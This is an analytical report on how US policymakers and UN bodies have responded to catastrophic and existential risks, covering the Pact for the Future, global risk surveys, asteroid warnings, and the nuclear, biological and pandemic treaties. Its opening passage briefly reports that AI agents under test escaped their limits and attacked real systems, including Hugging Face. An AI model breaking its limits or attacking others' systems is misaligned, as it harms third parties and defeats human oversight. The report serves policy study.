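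AI incidents in 2026 were a second test of whether policymakers in the United States find such risks far-fetched. In July and August, several companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had broken out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. In one incident, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

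In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the probability of extinction suddenly became a serious question for lawmakers and investors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. He was also planning a briefing for senators and representatives of both parties.

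President Trump nevertheless refused to slow development. His executive orders had prioritized removing barriers to AI over adding restrictions, and in June 2026 he told the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published that January, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The strategy therefore acknowledges a danger, but "imperfect alignment" may well refer to ordinary malfunctions rather than extinction.

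Voters do not seem to have demanded this policy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent chose "too little". Later, Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI. Neither result shows that people would base their vote on the issue.

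Congress had made more progress with a narrower rule. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the national security survey, 96 per cent of respondents said a human must make any such decision. The committee left out a senator's separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The approved language would not slow AI companies or give China an advantage in developing AI, which probably made it easier to accept.

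### What this implies for the three explanations

This evidence gives the least support to the view that the research itself is at fault. On that view, asteroids should feature more in official planning than AI. That may still be true of routine planning, but in 2026 Congress argued about AI, for which the risk estimates are among the weakest. Better research might still help governments decide what to do. The survey respondents divided evenly on whether there would be reliable warning signs before human-level AI, and governments need a view on that to write a sensible emergency plan.

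Psychology explains the timing well. The adviser who recalled September 2001 expected governments to act only after a disaster, and Congress became much more active once AI systems had attacked real targets. Political incentives explain the president's refusal only in part, because most voters said they wanted more regulation. Competition with China explains it better, and it appears in the societal row of the Warwick table, where the interviewees saw no opportunities for improvement.

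Some evidence also supports improving procedure, because both the interviewees and the survey respondents complained that their institutions had no way to turn concern into action. A better procedure could keep officials' attention on a risk between crises, but it could not stop a president who has heard the warnings and prefers to go ahead. Climate policy has had such procedures for decades, and governments still fall short.

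A few months of American politics is limited evidence, and Congress may still pass a law. Perhaps the president and his closest advisers simply do not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither the interviews nor the surveys reached people at that level, whose disbelief could decide policy even if few specialists share it.

### A study that could decide between them

None of this research measured belief and action in the same people. A better study would start by asking several hundred officials and legislators in several countries, in confidence, how likely they consider a given catastrophe and how likely they think their colleagues consider it. If most took it seriously but expected their colleagues to dismiss it, the obstacle would be fear for their reputations, and publishing the results might reduce that fear.

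The researchers could then offer briefings with randomly varied content. Half the participants would receive a careful estimate from a structured panel, and half a description of the hazard without one. Separately, half would learn that their own voters support a particular precaution and that most of its benefits would stay in their own country. If only the estimate led to more action, the result would support the critics of the research. If only the political information did, incentives would be the better explanation. A third variation could test the effect of international competition by telling some participants that a rival government had promised to match whatever they did.

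Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10 per cent of participants would take some recorded action anyway, such as tabling an amendment or assigning staff, and a briefing raised this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 people with that briefing and 200 without it. The same 400 people might be enough for all the comparisons, because each person can take part in every comparison at once, provided the briefings do not change one another's effects. García Martínez and her colleagues met more than 70 parliamentarians in about half a year, so a well-funded team could feasibly run such a study.

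Researchers cannot randomly assign national laws, so a study of procedure would need a different design. They could follow a group of countries or American states as some adopt a legal duty to assess catastrophic risks, and compare changes in those governments' budgets and plans with changes in governments that have not yet adopted one. The study would have to run for several years, because a new budget line takes much longer to appear than a signature on a statement.

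## What the United Nations has taken up since 2021

Nobody has yet followed governments in this way, but the recent history of the United Nations allows a smaller test. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed six measures close to what many existential risk researchers wanted, and member states have since had five years to adopt, weaken or ignore them.

### Six proposals in "Our Common Agenda"

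In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states asked Guterres for recommendations on the organisation's future. He replied on 10 September 2021 with the report *Our Common Agenda*. Toby Ord was one of the outside experts who contributed. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Ord urged institutions to address risks worse than COVID-19 and stressed that "future generations" does not simply mean young people.

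Both points appear in the published report. Guterres treated young people and future generations as separate groups, and wrote that the pandemic should prepare institutions for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". His examples included a biological attack, a nuclear event and a technology that escapes effective regulation. Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many proposals of this kind in a single UN report.

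Guterres used the field's vocabulary loosely in places. He called the ability to spread large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity, a term few researchers would apply to it. He also looked ahead mostly to about 2100, a short period by longtermist philosophers' standards.

His six proposals were:

- a Futures Lab to assess how major policies would affect the future and to report regularly on catastrophic risks
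- a Special Envoy for Future Generations to represent people expected to be born over the next hundred years
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, as a forum acting on behalf of future generations
- a declaration by member states on their duties to future generations
- an Emergency Platform to bring together governments, UN agencies and others in any sufficiently large global crisis
- a global risk report every five years

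The Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's main bodies under the Charter, supervised territories on their way to independence. It has been inactive since the last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994.

Guterres could start a lab or write a risk report with the staff he had, but states would have to fund an envoy's post, and the Emergency Platform needed new authority. A new role for the Trusteeship Council would probably require an amendment to the Charter. World leaders agreed at a 2005 summit that states should delete the Charter's chapter on the council, but the chapter is still there.

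### What states adopted in 2024

Guterres wanted a Summit of the Future in 2023 to settle these questions, but it took place in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, which contains 56 actions, along with a Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations. None of the three is legally binding. The UN's scientific panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact.

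In the Pact's second paragraph, the leaders say that the world faces "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make" (United Nations, *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, 2024). They do not define "existential risk" or list the risks, and none of the 56 actions has the term in its title.

A 17 July 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) warned that the world risked "tipping irreversibly" into persistent crisis and breakdown. The final version keeps the warning but drops "irreversibly". Researchers would probably have kept that word, which is central to their idea of an existential catastrophe. The negotiators may have removed it only to tidy the sentence.

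The table follows each proposal from 2021 to late 2026.

| Proposed in 2021 | Text adopted in 2024 | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Futures Lab | general support for more foresight across the UN | a network that teaches foresight and writes scenarios |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | states "take note" of the proposal | no envoy; the appointment is on hold |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | no action devoted to it | an inactive council |
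| Declaration on future generations | adopted in full | a non-binding text, due for review in 2028 |
| Emergency Platform | a request to "consider approaches" to global shocks | no platform; an internal team and a short paper |
| Global risk report | no action devoted to it | two reports, published in 2025 and 2026 |

The phrase about the envoy is weaker than it sounds, because in UN usage to "take note" of something means neither approval nor disapproval, as the General Assembly confirmed in 2001. The idea of an envoy was old, and United Nations University traces a similar one to the 1987 report of the Brundtland Commission. After months of difficult negotiations before the summit, many observers assumed that states had dropped the envoy.

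The Declaration defines future generations as all those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This separates them from people alive today, as Ord had stressed. The distinction did not carry over well to the main part of the Pact, where all four actions in the chapter on "Youth and future generations" are about children and young people.

The definition also assumes that future generations will exist. The Declaration covers subjects such as poverty, education, migration, health and the environment, and asks governments to prepare for "future global shocks", but it does not mention human extinction. A government could fulfil all its commitments on education and public debt without reducing the risk of nuclear war.

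### The Emergency Platform

The Emergency Platform was the proposal that could have mattered most in a catastrophe. Most UN agencies deal with one kind of hazard, so a disaster that stopped trade, ruined harvests and overwhelmed hospitals at once would have no obvious lead agency. Ordinary emergencies were already stretching the system. Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) reports that the number of people needing humanitarian help rose from just over 80 million in 2013 to more than 406 million in 2022.

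Guterres set out the details in March 2023 in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*. He wanted the General Assembly to give him standing authority to convene a platform automatically whenever a large enough shock occurred. The platform would operate only for a limited time. The shock could be a pandemic, a major cyberattack, an event in outer space or something nobody had foreseen, so officials would not have to predict which kind of catastrophe would occur.

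In the adopted text, Action 54 of the Pact, states asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". The text does not create a platform or give him any new power.

Negotiators worked mostly in closed meetings, so the public record does not fully show which states opposed the platform, but the wording suggests what worried them. Any response must respect "national ownership and consent", which protects governments from an uninvited UN operation. It must also support existing agencies without duplicating their work, and respect the established arrangements for coordinating humanitarian aid. These last two conditions protect bodies that might have lost influence to a platform.

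According to another sentence, an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock", although its effects might in some cases spread across several sectors. This leaves wars to the Security Council rather than the Secretary-General. It also complicates the response to nuclear war, the catastrophe that UN documents mention most. The war itself would not qualify as a shock, but the famine after it might, so governments could lose time arguing about which one they were dealing with.

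The only open challenge to the Pact at the summit also concerned sovereignty. Russia, supported by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria, proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Sudan joined the amendment's six backers in voting against the motion. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Argentina dissociated itself from it.

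The Emergency Platform had already disappeared from the text before that vote, so the vote does not show who weakened it. The objectors lost by 143 to 7, but they could have had far more influence in the earlier negotiations, which aimed at consensus.

After the Pact's adoption, Guterres said it included measures "to mount an immediate and co-ordinated response to complex shocks", according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*. That was a generous description, since the Pact's request to consider approaches is much weaker than such measures.

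His office has since done some of the preparatory work. According to the UN's online tracker, *Action 54(a)*, an internal task team started in 2025 and completed a short paper with definitions and a list of existing mechanisms. Consultations with member states were due in the last quarter of that year, but as of January 2026 the tracker still listed them as the next step. Guterres had also promised to finish standard operating procedures for such shocks by December 2025, and it is unclear whether they are now complete. The procedures would be useful even without a platform, because officials would at least know whom to call in a crisis.

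### The global risk reports

The risk report met less resistance because Guterres's own staff could produce it. In March 2024, staff recruiting survey participants told them that the report would appear before the summit (United Nations, 2024). The Secretariat published it on 3 July 2025, according to The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* (2025). A second report followed in September 2026, sooner than the five-year interval Guterres had proposed.

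The first report is based on an online survey conducted from February to May 2024. United Nations (2024) received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. Most of the excluded responses were incomplete. The largest groups were risk experts and academics (436) and civil society organisations (387). Only 83 responses came from representatives of member states and 86 from UN staff, so about 15 per cent of the sample were policymakers in the sense used here. Europe and North America accounted for 46 per cent of respondents and sub-Saharan Africa for 20 per cent.

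Respondents rated 28 risks from 1 to 7 on their likelihood of harming a large part of humanity by 2050 and on their severity. The analysts combined the two ratings into an importance score. Inaction on climate change ranked first, followed by large-scale pollution, disinformation and natural hazards. Most of the dangers on the academic lists ranked lower. The table also gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how prepared multilateral institutions were.

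| Risk in the 2024 survey | Rank for importance (of 28) | Importance score | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Biological risks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Geoengineering disasters | 26 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| Event in space, such as an asteroid impact or solar storm | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

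Like the top band of a national risk matrix, a severity score of 7 covers both a disaster that kills millions and one that kills everyone. Judging by the size of the scores, the analysts appear to have multiplied likelihood by severity. If so, an extremely unlikely event that ended humanity would score 7 (1 × 7), while a near-certain event of middling severity would score 28 (7 × 4). Pollution ranks above nuclear weapons partly because respondents think it is already happening.

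Across all 28 risks, preparedness averaged 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale. Respondents thought institutions were better at identifying risks (4.7) than at making them less likely or limiting the damage (4.1 for each). They gave the lowest rating to events in space, although Boyd and Wilson consider the UN's asteroid work a model for other hazards. Many respondents may not have known about that work, or may have been thinking of solar storms. Each person rated preparedness for only five randomly chosen risks, so at most about 200 people rated each risk, and small differences between risks mean little.

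The survey also asked what prevents a better response. Weak governance or coordination was the most common answer, with 1,568 mentions, followed by lack of political consensus with 1,388, wrong priorities with 871, inadequate data with 823 and inadequate funding with 640. These answers somewhat support the view that institutions and incentives matter more than the quality of research. But they are untested opinions, and many respondents worked for organisations accredited to the UN, which probably made them more inclined to see international coordination as the solution.

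The second report came out on 15 September 2026. It covers about 1,300 people in 155 countries, surveyed between 19 February and 24 April, according to the United Nations and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk. Thirty-six per cent expected it to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years. Inaction on climate change still ranked first for importance, although some headlines presented war as the world's greatest fear.

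Concern about AI also rose sharply, but respondents considered multilateral institutions least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that, among the 28 risks, AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th for preparedness, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. In the first survey, AI had ranked about 21st and geoengineering about 22nd.

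Pandemics and biological risks lost the most importance. In 2024 they were in the top ten in several regions, and two years later they were in none. Vaccines and surveillance have not improved enough to explain the drop, so fading memory, which Wiener and Posner would expect, seems a likelier explanation. However, the two surveys did not have the same respondents, and war may have pushed other dangers down the list. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* relays the report's warning that risks which attract less attention often lose funding too.

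### The disaster-reduction office

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has engaged with the research more directly than Guterres's staff have. It supports the Sendai Framework, the 2015 agreement that Boyd and Wilson criticise for omitting global catastrophic risks. In 2020 the office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific academies and associations, published a catalogue of 302 hazards. They then wanted to know which of them could grow into global or existential catastrophes.

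Their answer was the 2023 study by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues. Stauffer, the lead author, worked at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation that advises diplomats on catastrophic risk, and Jenty Kirsch-Wood was an official in the disaster office. They called for a better understanding of extreme scenarios, so that governments could prepare for unknown events as well as known ones and improve their models of how failures spread.

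To inform that study, the office and the science council also commissioned an introduction to the field from two researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The introduction, published as Sundaram and Mani (2025) in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, explains the main definitions, describes how researchers classify these risks, and reviews who governs them and where the gaps are.

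According to Sundaram and Mani, early researchers usually traced a single chain of events, for example from nuclear war to soot, cold and famine, while more recent work examines how several weaknesses combine in connected systems. The newer approach suits a disaster office because its staff can reduce a weakness, such as dependence on a few grain exporters, without knowing which hazard will expose it.

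In their review, Sundaram and Mani also found no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on global catastrophic or existential risk, and African authors accounted for 1.1 per cent of the publications they counted. Advice commissioned from Cambridge and Geneva can give UN staff a sound summary of the literature, but relying on this research is a problem for a UN body because most member states had no part in producing the research.

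So far, the study and the review have given the office's staff better definitions and some useful contacts, but neither has changed what governments have to do. The Sendai Framework runs until 2030, and the negotiations over its successor will be the next good opportunity to include these risks. If the new agreement requires national plans to cover them, the two documents will have contributed to a decision.

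### The budget crisis and UN80

On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the summit, the UN announced that Guterres would appoint the envoy. Guy Ryder, the senior official for policy, said it would happen "in the coming weeks". Tilbury (2026) reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that the budget committee, which consists of member states, declined to fund the post in June 2025. Tilbury also reports that the Secretariat had finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal by July, but the proposed 2026 budget did not include the post. The UN's official tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and its reform programme.

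That programme, UN80, began in March 2025, when the UN was short of cash because some members, above all the United States, were paying late or not at all. Guterres produced three sets of proposals, covering administrative savings, the thousands of tasks that states have given the UN, and the organisation's structure. As of November 2025, the whole UN system's resources were likely to fall from $66 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN presents UN80 Initiative Action Plan, setting coordinated path for system-wide reforms* (2025). Guterres has said that UN80 is meant only to protect the most important work, not to solve the financial crisis.

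The crisis gave states a good reason to refuse new posts, because it is hard to defend hiring an envoy for people who do not yet exist while cutting aid to people who are hungry now. But the envoy would have been cheap. If the office cost $5 million a year, it would take about 0.15 per cent of a central budget of roughly $3.5 billion. Lack of money can explain why the appointment stalled in 2025, but states had already avoided endorsing the envoy and removed the Emergency Platform in September 2024, before UN80 existed.

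United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that the reform makes an envoy more useful, because someone has to look beyond short-term savings. The argument has some merit, since an organisation that cuts quickly is likely to cut foresight and preparation before services that people already use. However, the states making the cuts would also have to pay for an envoy who objects to them.

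Some parts of the reform might help in a global catastrophe, though the planners' main aim is to do existing work with less money. Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026) describes plans to create joint knowledge hubs and to improve cooperation between humanitarian and development agencies, which would be valuable after any large disaster.

Smaller arrangements for future generations have continued without an envoy. Guterres's office is responsible for setting up a network of contact people across UN bodies, and planned the network's first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have formed a group of supportive states. In March 2026 the General Assembly adopted new rules for creating and reviewing mandates, but these did not lift the hold on appointing an envoy. In July the Assembly's president held an informal meeting on progress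 with the Pact.

Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, contrasts this with the European Union. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, which it presented as a contribution to the Pact. A commissioner is responsible for the strategy, and a progress report is due in 2028. However, the Commission's president had promised such a commissioner in July 2024, two months before the summit, so the Declaration was probably not the main cause of the strategy. The strategy is largely about housing, jobs, education and regional decline, and has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

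### How much of this was uptake

The disaster office's study is the clearest case of the UN taking up existential risk research, because the office would not have produced it if the field did not exist. However, the study was the work of UN staff, and member states have made no decision that depends on it.

The Pact does little more than mention existential risk. Two decades of research probably influenced the wording of that mention, but it is hard to find one of the Pact's 56 actions that would be different without the research. The mention is still of some use to supporters, who can now quote heads of government when a diplomat calls the subject eccentric. García Martínez found that a list of well-known names helped her in the same way with British parliamentarians.

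The Declaration and the risk reports fall somewhere in between. The Declaration includes Ord's distinction between young people and future generations, though UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had already adopted a declaration on duties to future generations in 1997. That text had no visible effect on policy, so there is reason to expect little from a second one. The risk reports go a small way towards the regular scientific assessments that Jehn and colleagues want, but the World Economic Forum had published a similar survey for years, and the idea may well have come from that survey.

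None of the six proposals has brought new money or authority. The ones put in place are those that Guterres could carry out alone or that cost governments nothing. This fits an explanation based on political incentives better than one based on disbelief, since states accepted the strongest language about the danger but refused modest powers for dealing with it. Some governments may also have had good reasons to refuse. A state that has experienced foreign intervention can take the risk of a pandemic seriously and still distrust an emergency power it cannot veto.

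Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor will be free to drop the risk report and the Futures Lab, because states have not required either. Member states have committed to meeting to discuss the Declaration again during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028, and the Secretary-General must report to that meeting on what governments have done.

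## How United Nations bodies have handled five catastrophic risks

The Pact for the Future mentions catastrophic risks only in general terms, but UN bodies have dealt with some specific hazards for decades. Their record is a better test of the two views of the UN than the Pact is. The table compares five hazards as of late November 2026. It includes bodies that are legally separate from the UN but work closely with it, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

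| Hazard | Who acts | Binding rules | Checks on compliance | Who pays | What happened when it was tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | a warning network and a group of space agencies | none | none, though observatories check one another's results | national space agencies | a warning went to all UN members in January 2025 |
| Nuclear war | treaty members, the IAEA, a scientific panel | yes, for treaty members | inspections of states without nuclear weapons | members, through compulsory contributions | fewer nuclear states than once feared, but three failed review conferences in a row |
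| Biological weapons | treaty members and a tiny support unit | yes, for treaty members | none | members, on a very small budget | the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban |
| Pandemics | World Health Organization (WHO) | health regulations; the Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force | governments report on themselves | members and donors | negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for a key annex |
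| Advanced AI | a scientific panel, a yearly Dialogue, Security Council briefings | none | none | the UN Secretariat provides staff | first report and first Dialogue in July 2026 |

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In 2013 the UN's committee on outer space endorsed two bodies for asteroid defence, neither of which can give orders to a government. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories and the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid.

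But they did agree in advance on what would count as a threat. The network warns governments about any object more than about 10 metres wide that has over a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The planning group becomes active at the same probability if the object is wider than 50 metres. Planning on the ground should begin when the probability reaches 10 per cent.

No asteroid met these criteria until 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile found on 27 December 2024. A month later, IAWN issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The notice gave the asteroid's width as 40 to 90 metres and warned that an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia.

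IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and the statements on the web page SMPAG's *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* show how the estimate changed.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | orbit centres compare their results |
| 29 January | 1.3% | the network notifies the UN |
| 31 January | 1.3% | the planning group meets and decides to keep watching |
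| 5 February | 1.6% | the planning group considers it premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | none (this was the peak) |
| 21 February | below 1% | the network waits to confirm the drop |
| 23 February | 0.004% | the network withdraws the warning the next day |

The probability rose before it fell because of the way astronomers calculate it. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid could be on the date in question. If every point on the strip is equally likely and the Earth covers 1 per cent of it, the chance of an impact is 1 per cent. If new observations cut the strip to a third of its length and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero. The first notice had told governments that the figure might reach a couple of tens of per cent by April but would more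 likely drop below 1 per cent.

The arrangement worked as intended. Three centres, in the United States and Europe, calculated the impact probability independently, and the network sent its notice once their results agreed. The space agencies had also been practising, meeting weekly since August 2024 to plan a response to a hypothetical asteroid. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), this was the first asteroid warning the UN had sent to all its members.

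The UN's contribution was modest. NASA and the European Space Agency would have tracked the asteroid anyway, and they published their estimates online. But most countries along the possible impact path do not belong to the planning group. The UN gave their governments an official source of information, which an association of space agencies would have had no obvious duty to provide.

It was also an easy test, because the asteroid was too small to cause a global catastrophe and the risk disappeared before any agency had to pay for a mission. The James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at about 60 metres in March 2025, large enough to destroy a city. If the risk had persisted, astronomers would have lost sight of the asteroid from April 2025 until June 2028, and agencies would have had four and a half years to act after it reappeared. They would then have had to decide who would pay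 and who would bear the blame if a failed deflection moved the impact to another country.

Even the cooperation was more limited than the membership list suggests. The planning group has 20 members, including the agencies of China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Pakistan, but neither Russia nor Ukraine appears on the attendance lists for its two regular meetings in 2025. NASA contributed to the October meeting, held during a US government shutdown, only through a recording.

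Funding is also a weakness, although the sums are small. The *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) reports that money for the coordinator of the group's legal team had run out in August 2024, and the chair had to ask members for help. The legal team studies who would be liable if an asteroid deflection went wrong, which is the question most likely to divide governments in a real emergency.

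### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but nobody inspects their progress. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

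The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done fairly well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb had American or Soviet protection and less need of one. Inspections may reveal a determined government's weapons program without stopping it. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and Security Council sanctions have not made it disarm.

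The second half has done worse. Members review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document, which requires unanimity. The 2026 conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May without one. Members last agreed on a document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

Negotiators had removed one contentious passage after another in the hope of agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) describes what had gone from the text by the last day:

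- a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations
- concern about North Korea's nuclear programme
- a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then decided not to submit even this weaker text for adoption. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and points out that a single regional issue had also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. This might produce a document, but it would leave out Iran and North Korea, the cases where the treaty is under most strain. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful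 uses of nuclear energy.

The treaty stays in force when a conference fails, so inspections continue and members are still bound by their commitments. Failed conferences are more likely to weaken the treaty gradually, as states without nuclear weapons lose patience with a bargain that they have kept but the nuclear powers have not.

### A panel on the effects of nuclear war

The General Assembly has created a panel of 21 independent scientists to study what a nuclear war would do to the climate, health, farming and the world economy, from the first days to decades afterwards. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the panel in 2024.

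The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the panel on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China voted in favour, and the United States, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to persuade their NATO allies to oppose the panel, but no other NATO member did, and eight voted in favour, according to UNA-UK. The full Assembly confirmed the decision on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).

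In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, British diplomats argued that a new panel would add little because governments had known the consequences since they wrote the NPT in 1968. Nobody disputes that a nuclear war would be devastating, but the panel still has open questions to study. Scientists disagree about how much a given war would cool the climate and how many people would starve, and the scale of the damage matters for planning. RAND's 2024 assessment for the American government rated the evidence on indirect effects as weaker than the evidence on direct ones.

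The proposal passed because of the voting rules. Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* explains that this committee decides by majority, unlike other multilateral disarmament meetings. All three opponents are permanent members of the Security Council, and any one of them could have vetoed the proposal there, but they had no veto in the Assembly.

Secretary-General António Guterres named the panel's 21 members in July 2025, and they are due to present their findings in 2027. The panel has no power over nuclear arsenals. At most, it could give governments an agreed estimate of the harm their countries would suffer from a nuclear war between other countries. They could use that estimate to press the nuclear powers or to plan their food supplies.

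### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 member states but no system for checking whether they comply. Members are supposed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories, but many submit none.

The Soviet Union began the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention almost immediately, although it had helped write the treaty and was one of the three governments responsible for its official records. It expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

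The lack of inspectors also makes false accusations hard to disprove. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the convention's complaint procedure when it asked the Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against the request, and the other ten members abstained.

In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made a broader accusation about more than 300 laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026) notes that he offered no documented proof. The convention gives no neutral inspector the power to visit the laboratories and check his claim. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their alleged production.

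In 2022 members agreed to add a fourth person to the convention's three-person support unit. Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that the convention's budget, about $1.4 million a year, was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Four people can organise meetings and collect declarations, but they could not inspect the world's laboratories even if members allowed it.

There are technical reasons for the lack of inspections. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and specialised plants, and inspectors can measure enriched uranium. But a vaccine factory can grow a dangerous bacterium in the same tanks as a harmless one, and a small sample is enough to restart production after inspectors leave. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that the visits would miss violations and expose its biotechnology companies' secrets.

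In 2022 members also created a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree on a more modest package that would have set up one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international assistance. It must finish by the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

In September 2026, UNIDIR (2026) was still holding discussions on scientific advice for the Biological Weapons Convention. In November, UNIDIR's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) argued that new measures should also cover biological threats to agriculture and materiel, and those that AI makes possible, although members had not yet agreed on measures with a narrower scope.

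### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations are binding and require governments to promptly report outbreaks that might spread across borders. COVID-19 exposed the regulations' limits. China was slow to share information in the first weeks, WHO could not send investigators without China's consent, and many governments later closed their borders against WHO's advice without any penalty.

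WHO members began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement in late 2021 and adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only states that ratify it, and only after 60 have done so. Those states would have to strengthen disease surveillance, prepare national plans and train health workers. They would also have to promote the transfer of technology to poorer countries, on terms agreed by the parties to each transfer. The agreement states that WHO gains no authority to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. A conference of members would review progress, but without inspections.

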